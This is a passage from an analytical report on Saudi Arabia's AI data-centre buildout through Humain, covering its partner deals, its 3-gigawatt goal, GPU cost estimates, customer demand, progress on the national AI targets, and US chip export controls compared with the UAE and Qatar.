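| xAI | A data centre of at least 500 MW | Framework agreement |
| AWS | More than $5 billion of joint investment; up to 150,000 GPUs in Riyadh | AWS's Saudi cloud region due to open in 2026 |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW, starting in 2026 | Target |
| Together AI | A new 250 MW data centre | Partnership announced |
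| DataVolt | 100 MW at Oxagon | Under construction, due in 2028 |

The Nvidia plan has changed the most. In May 2025 Nvidia announced up to 500 megawatts of capacity with several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, starting with a cluster of 18,000. In November 2025 the companies changed this to as many as 600,000 GPUs over three years, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. They also added sites in the United States, so the 600,000 figure doesn't show how many GPUs will go to Saudi Arabia.

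The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported a smaller but more detailed plan in October 2026, for up to 84 megawatts. Of this, 14 megawatts are for about 6,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and the other 70 are for about 21,000 newer Vera Rubin GPUs, due in mid-2027. An unnamed American customer would get 50 of those 70 megawatts, and Humain's own cloud would get the remaining 20. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) notes that Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts are part of the earlier targets or in addition to them.

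The other American projects are at different stages. Parvathy S, in *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*, describes the agreement with xAI as a framework, which leaves the binding terms for later contracts. Humain "is targeting" the Qualcomm figure, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised the chipmaker. AWS is further along. Its cloud region was ready to launch in 2026, according to Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*. But AWS will run that region and its GPUs itself, so it adds more to the kingdom's capacity than to Humain's.

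The table's rows overlap, so their sum would count some capacity more than once. Some rows count chips, some buildings and some customers, and the same megawatt can appear in all three. For example, xAI is to be Humain's partner in the first cluster of 18,000 Nvidia GPUs, so some of xAI's capacity is already in the Nvidia row.

### Three goals: 1.9, 3 and 6 gigawatts

In early September 2026, Humain aimed to reach 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. It told Bloomberg it was still on schedule despite the war between the United States and Iran. Two months later, the PIF and Aramco gave the 2030 goal as 3 gigawatts. Their release did not mention the earlier figure or explain the increase.

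The goal may have risen because Aramco is contributing computing assets as well as cash, because the new figure counts capacity differently (for instance, by including sites that partners own), or simply because ambitions have grown. On the old path, Humain would have added about 1 gigawatt a year between 2030 and 2034 and passed 3 gigawatts in 2031. The new goal brings that point forward by about a year and does not conflict with the goal for 2034. Humain was already inviting bids for infrastructure at a 6-gigawatt campus in May 2026, according to MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026).

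Meeting either goal would require adding capacity much faster. The whole country added about 400 megawatts between 2021 and early 2026, or just under 100 a year. Humain alone would have to add roughly 700 megawatts in each of the next four years to grow from a small base to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

### How many GPUs, and at what cost?

The October plan with Nvidia assigns 84 megawatts to about 27,000 GPUs, or 3.1 kilowatts each. This is more than the chip alone draws, because the servers and network around it also need power. As a rough estimate, 3 gigawatts would run about 960,000 GPUs at the same ratio.

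The estimate assumes that Humain fills every megawatt with similar hardware. In the plan, a Blackwell GPU uses 2.3 kilowatts and the newer Vera Rubin GPU uses 3.3. At that rate, 3 gigawatts could power 900,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. Chips sold in 2029 may well use even more electricity, in which case Humain would have fewer GPUs but more computing power.

The GPU loan gives a rough price. Up to $293.3 million for about 25 megawatts is $11.7 million a megawatt, or $35 billion for 3 gigawatts. Three assumptions matter here:

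1. **The loan covers the full price of the GPUs.** Lenders often finance only part of a purchase. If this loan pays for 70%, the total rises to $50 billion.
2. **The price per megawatt stays the same until 2030.** It could move either way as new chips come out.
3. **Humain buys all the chips itself.** If customers bring their own GPUs and rent only the building and power, Humain's share of the bill would be much lower.

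The estimate leaves out buildings, cooling and power plants. At this price, Aramco's $2.6 billion would buy GPUs for about 220 megawatts if Humain spent it on nothing else.

By the same calculation, the November loans cover little of the cost. They grew out of a non-binding framework of January 2026, in which the National Infrastructure Fund offered up to $1.2 billion towards as much as 250 megawatts, according to Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026). GPUs for 250 megawatts would cost about $2.9 billion at the November price, so the framework could have paid for less than half of them, even if none of the money had gone to the grid.

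The second loan, for grid connections, works out at about $0.4 million per megawatt of future capacity, or 3% of the cost of the GPUs. Nexithon Technologies reads the loan as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler reason to build the grid first is that a substation takes a long time to build and works with any chip, while a GPU bought too early loses value in a warehouse. If customers don't come, the state will have wasted a few hundred million dollars on grid connections rather than tens of billions on chips.

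### Will there be enough customers?

Davis sees a timing problem in the planned listing. Listing would bring permanent capital and audited accounts, which should make it cheaper for Humain to borrow. But a listing in 2029 would come midway through construction, with most of the spending still ahead, so investors would have to value data centres that don't yet exist. Humain could wait until more of them earn money, but it would depend on its state owners for longer, which the PIF wants to avoid.

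Another doubt is whether Humain can sign long-term customers, which Hancock points out may be hard in the current geopolitical climate. In March 2026 drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS had to move its customers' work to other regions. A company can manage without a chatbot for a day, but a bank or hospital that runs on a Gulf data centre will want a second site elsewhere, which offsets some of the savings from cheap power. Humain also needs US export licences for its most advanced chips.

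Humain says demand already exists. Amin said in August that demand for "sovereign" computing, which keeps data and models under the customer's control, continued to grow. AMD says its joint venture with Humain and Cisco is still on track for 1 gigawatt because customer demand is strong. Several customers have come forward, although most have not yet made a firm commitment. Nebius, an AI cloud provider, may take up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, half of what is under construction, but Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes the agreement as preliminary. Mistral will "explore" using Humain's data centres. There is still no final agreement on the 50 megawatts for the unnamed American customer.

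The most ambitious deal is with Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents out computing for open-source models. Techstrong.it reports that the Saudi site would roughly triple Together AI's data-centre capacity, and that the company's chief executive has spoken of local resistance to new data centres in the United States. That resistance is a good argument for building in Saudi Arabia, because it doesn't depend on Saudi subsidies or demand.

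Together AI expects the partnership to bring in more than $5 billion of gross annualised revenue in its first year. That is a lot for 250 megawatts. At 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, the site would hold about 80,000 GPUs, and each would have to bring in about $62,000 a year, or $7 an hour around the clock. The partnership may include other sites, which would lower the amount needed per GPU. "Gross" revenue may also mean everything Together AI's customers pay, and the company did not say how much of that would go to Humain.

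Some of the demand also depends on Saudi money. According to Middle East AI News, Aramco's venture arm led the $800 million funding round that Together AI closed in July 2026, a few weeks before the data-centre deal. Humain's venture fund would make such links routine by investing in companies that promise to use Saudi data centres. These customers are weaker evidence of demand than customers who chose Saudi Arabia without Saudi capital, though they may still be good customers, and large chipmakers elsewhere have also invested in their buyers. An investor in the planned listing would want to know how much of Humain's revenue comes from each kind.

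## How many targets have been met, and how does Saudi Arabia compare with its Gulf neighbours?

By late 2026 Saudi Arabia had met one of its 2020 goals, by one measure. SDAIA's president had promised a place in the world's top 15, and the Global AI Index ranked the country 14th. Published figures on training and investment suggest progress, but they don't measure the same things as the targets. Saudi Arabia trails the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in computing, as the UAE has larger plans and easier access to American chips.

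### The targets with four years left

When the government named 2026 the Year of AI, the Saudi Gazette listed the results so far in an article that Zawya republished. The article gives totals for training and funding without explaining how they were counted, and it has no figures for startups, publications or open data.

| Target for 2030 | Latest figure | Does it measure the target? |
|---|---|---|
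| 40% of the workforce with basic data and AI literacy | More than 1 million participants in the SAMAI programme (Zawya) | No, it counts participants of any kind |
| 15,000 specialists and 5,000 experts | More than 11,000 specialists trained (Zawya) | Partly, since trained people may not work in the field |
| SAR 75 billion ($20 billion) of investment | $9.1 billion raised by companies (Zawya) | No, it is a different quantity |
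| 300 startups | None in Zawya's list | – |
| Top 20 in publications | None in Zawya's list | – |
| Top 10 in open data | None in Zawya's list | – |
| "High maturity" of legislation | A privacy law in force, AI rules mostly voluntary or in draft | SDAIA named no scale |
| Top 15 in AI (from the launch speech) | 14th in the 2025 Global AI Index (Zawya) | Yes, if this is the right index |

SAMAI comes closest to the literacy target. SDAIA launched it in September 2024 with the education and human resources ministries. It aimed to teach a million citizens what AI is, how to use it at work and what ethical problems it raises, according to *One Million Saudi in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database. A million people signed up in under two years, which is fast.

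But the 2020 target is 40% of the workforce. Saudi Arabia has roughly 17 million workers, most of them foreigners, so meeting the target would take nearly 7 million people. If SDAIA counted only the 4 million or so Saudis in work, it would still need 1.6 million. Some SAMAI participants are probably students, and the count may include people who started a course but never finished it.

The figure of 11,000 specialists has a similar problem because it doesn't show how many of them now work in data and AI. If all of them did, the kingdom would be 55% of the way to its combined target of 20,000. SDAIA could probably find the number from employment records, since it already holds most of the state's data.

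The $9.1 billion is the total funding that AI companies operating in the kingdom have secured. The $20 billion investment target is broader because it also includes what the government and established companies spend on their own data and AI projects, and $8 billion of it is meant to come from abroad. The funding equals 46% of the target, but that percentage is not a clear measure of progress, because the $9.1 billion leaves out some of the spending that the target includes and nobody has published the foreign share.

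The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report put Saudi Arabia among the top ten countries for private AI investment, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among world’s top 10 for private AI investment* (2026). The ranking is better evidence that the sums are large by international standards, though it excludes state investment.

Saudi Arabia will probably meet the $20 billion investment target anyway, because of data centres. GPUs for Humain's planned 3 gigawatts would cost about $35 billion at the price implied by its November loan, so Humain could pass the target by building less than 60% of its plan. The $8 billion foreign part could also be met by AirTrunk's initial $3 billion and the $5 billion that AWS and Humain plan to invest, although some of that money would be Humain's own. Meeting the target this way would be little evidence of growth in startups and private investment,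 which the strategy was meant to encourage.

Arab News reports that the World Bank presented Saudi Arabia as a model for integrating government data, which lets ministries use one another's records. This is not evidence of progress on open data, which the public can use, because a government can integrate its records very well and still publish almost none of them.

### What does 14th place measure?

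The Global AI Index, which the British publisher Tortoise Media started in 2019, combines more than a hundred indicators into one score for each country. The indicators cover talent, infrastructure, the operating environment (such as regulation and public opinion), research, the development of models and tools, government strategy, and commercial activity.

SDAIA can fairly cite this index, since its president never specified a ranking and the index is broad and independent of the Saudi government. However, part of the score rewards governments for their AI strategies and funding, so a state with an ambitious programme gains points before the programme has achieved anything. A single score also hides a country's weaknesses, because strong government backing can make up for a small research base.

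IMD, a Swiss business school, covers 70 countries in its World Digital and AI Ranking. In 2026 Saudi Arabia came second for awareness of AI-related cybersecurity risks, and fourth both for implementing its national AI strategy and for companies' use of AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators in IMD’s 2026 ranking* (2026). These are ranks on single indicators, so they don't show where the kingdom stands in AI overall. IMD also relies partly on surveys of executives, whose answers about how well the government carries out its strategy reflect their confidence as much as the results.

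The least independent ranking is a November 2026 study by SDAIA itself, which placed the kingdom third in the world for growth in AI skills and for developing leading models. *Saudi Arabia ranks third globally in AI model development* (Joudah, 2026) reported the ranking for models. A ranking by growth favours countries that started with few skilled people. In model development, the United States and China are so far ahead that a country could come third with only a few models. SDAIA is also responsible for the results it was ranking, so its study is much weaker evidence than the Global AI Index.

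### The Emirati and Qatari programmes

The UAE started earlier than Saudi Arabia. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of its programme, was founded in 2018. G42 does much the same work as Humain. It builds data centres, sells cloud computing through its subsidiary Core42, and develops models. Its investors include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and Microsoft.

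The main Emirati project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which Particle.news' *U.S. Partners with Gulf States on AI Infrastructure, Reversing Export Restrictions* calls the largest AI data centre outside the United States. When the US and Emirati governments announced it in May 2025, the world had about 59 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to Goldman Sachs figures quoted by KVIA, so the campus would have added more than 8%. G42 is building a 1-gigawatt part of the campus, called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

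Qatar entered last, when its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, set up an AI company called Qai in December 2025. That month, Qai announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. The money is for sites in Qatar and abroad, so the total doesn't show how much capacity Qatar will get.

| | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main company | Humain | G42 | Qai |
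| Computing plans | 3 GW by 2030 | 5 GW campus, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | $20 billion venture with Brookfield |
| First large sites | First AMD systems live in August 2026, size not given | First 200 MW of Stargate UAE planned for 2026 | Company founded in December 2025 |
| Access to advanced US chips | Licence needed | No licence for the government, G42, Core42 and listed US companies | Licence needed |
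| Arabic models | ALLaM | Jais and Falcon | Fanar |
| State capital | PIF and Aramco | Mubadala and the AI investor MGX | Qatar Investment Authority |

The most important difference between Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar is their access to chips. All three have sovereign funds that can pay for large data centres, and none has much of an advantage in models. The UAE released Falcon and Jais in 2023, before Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Qatar's Fanar, but none of the four competes with the best American and Chinese models of late 2026.

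### How American chips reach the Gulf

American companies design nearly all the chips in these plans, so the US government can decide who buys them. Sellers need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to ship the most advanced chips to certain countries. These include Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which the bureau places in group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Group A:5, by contrast, consists mostly of close American allies.

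The Biden administration extended the controls to the Gulf in late 2023. ECFR's *Trump’s AI thaw* reports that this effectively barred shipments of Nvidia's best chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and halted or delayed their largest projects. In January 2025 the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put limits on chip sales to most of the world.

The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the month the president visited the Gulf. It also announced sales of hundreds of thousands of chips to Saudi and Emirati buyers. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that G42 stood to receive far more computing power than the rule would have allowed. But the deals were political agreements, and sellers still needed a licence for each buyer.

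The first large approvals came six months later, on 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list the requirements. The bureau said it would monitor compliance.

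The 35,000 chips approved for Humain would need about 80 megawatts, or less than 3% of its goal for 2030, at the 2.3 kilowatts per Blackwell GPU in its October 2026 plan with Nvidia. That plan has only 27,000 GPUs, but most are a newer and more powerful type. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explains that the limit is set in computing power. The plan could therefore still exceed it, and Humain would then need another approval.

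The UAE pulled ahead on 10 July 2026, when the bureau moved it from group D:4 to A:5. The change is limited because the bureau still requires a licence for advanced chips, except for particular buyers. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these are Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and a list of US companies and their subsidiaries. Any other Emirati company would still need a licence or its own approval.

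According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, the two companies are G42 and Core42, and their status expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become US companies by that date or apply again. G42 therefore had about nine months to do so. Hancock reports that G42's executives have held early talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. Saudi Arabia did not have A:5 status in September 2026.

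The latest change tightened the rules from 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence for chips it knows will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on the bureau's scale of processing power. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 16,000, so roughly 750 of them would reach it. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also restored the licence requirement for group D:4, so Humain's position did not improve.

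### The argument over China

American critics of the sales worry that China could benefit in three ways. A buyer could ship the chips on to China, rent them to a Chinese company over the internet, or fail to stop thieves from copying an American model stored in its data centre. The first worry led to the 2023 controls. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had both built close ties with Chinese technology firms, often because American firms were reluctant to work with them, according to ECFR.

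Supporters reply that refusing to sell also helps China. ECFR reports that when the US held back, Chinese companies offered the Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. American sales also give chipmakers revenue to spend on research. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* treats the policy as a gamble that these gains will outweigh the greater risk of leaks, and does not claim to know which side is right.

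The Gulf states have offered assurances of different strengths. The UAE's G42 sold its Chinese shareholdings and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The UAE also has its own export controls, and an American export control officer works there. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argued that the US decision in July to raise the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026). Saudi Arabia's main assurance is that Humain accepted the conditions of November 2025, but outsiders cannot judge how strict these are without seeing them.

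*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the US gave up too much in July. It says G42 can now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions, while the UAE made no new visible commitments on China or Russia. It also warns that the change lifted the limits on Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centres, because those limits were part of the licences.

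The November rule addresses much of the last point. The bureau put the new control in part 744 of its regulations, and the July rule left part 744 binding on approved buyers, so the control should cover G42 too. Enforcement will still be difficult, because a Chinese company can rent computing through a firm registered elsewhere, and the seller needs a licence only if it knows who the real customer is. The physical risk is easier to check, since an inspector can count chips in a building. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recommends formal oversight within a single international framework, which would also mean the Gulf states did not have to renegotiate access each time Washington changed its policy.

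### What the war changed

The war between the United States and Iran made the Gulf's data centres a military target. Since the March 2026 drone strikes on AWS, companies choosing a site in the Gulf have had to consider air defence as well as power, chips and price.

Leber and colleagues expected companies to be slow to invest and build in the region while the fighting continued. They also saw Gulf money going abroad, where it is safer from the war. MGX, for example, put more money into a data centre near Paris whose main tenant is the French developer Mistral. This protects Abu Dhabi's returns but adds no capacity in the UAE. Humain says it is still on schedule, but it is raising money and so has an incentive to say this.

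The war also helped the UAE get chips. The July rule cites the country's "key role" in advancing American interests during the US operation against Iran, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) connects the upgrade to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy. The conflict has made data centres riskier to build in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but Saudi Arabia has not gained the same easier access to chips.

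### Are Saudi Arabia and the UAE rivals?

Bloomberg calls Humain the "regional rival" of G42, and the two do compete for some customers. An AI developer that wants cheap power for training can use either Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Even a chatbot for Saudi users could run in the UAE, because the roughly 800 kilometres between Riyadh and Abu Dhabi add only a few milliseconds to a connection. Humain's largest prospective tenants, such as Together AI and the unnamed American customer in its Nvidia plan, could therefore choose Abu Dhabi instead, where a listed American company doesn't have to wait for a chip licence.

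Humain and G42 may have separate markets because Saudi ministries and other public bodies that must keep their data in the country will not rent computing from G42 in Abu Dhabi, whatever it charges. Aramco, which now owns part of Humain, is another natural customer. Saudi Arabia also has about three times the UAE's population, which gives Humain a larger home market for Arabic applications.

There is little sign so far that US chip approvals for one country reduce those for the other. The US approved the same number of chips for each company on the same day in 2025, and Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia to seek the UAE's new status. The countries compete mainly for foreign tenants. Humain needs these tenants because domestic demand alone seems unlikely to fill another 3 gigawatts of capacity in four years, when the whole country had less than half a gigawatt in early 2026.

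The licence gap therefore hurts Humain, and copying G42's solution would be difficult. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates told Hancock in September that Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington. Two months later Aramco bought its stake, which left Humain wholly owned by two Saudi state-controlled entities. To turn it into a US company, the PIF and Aramco would have to sell most of it to Americans.
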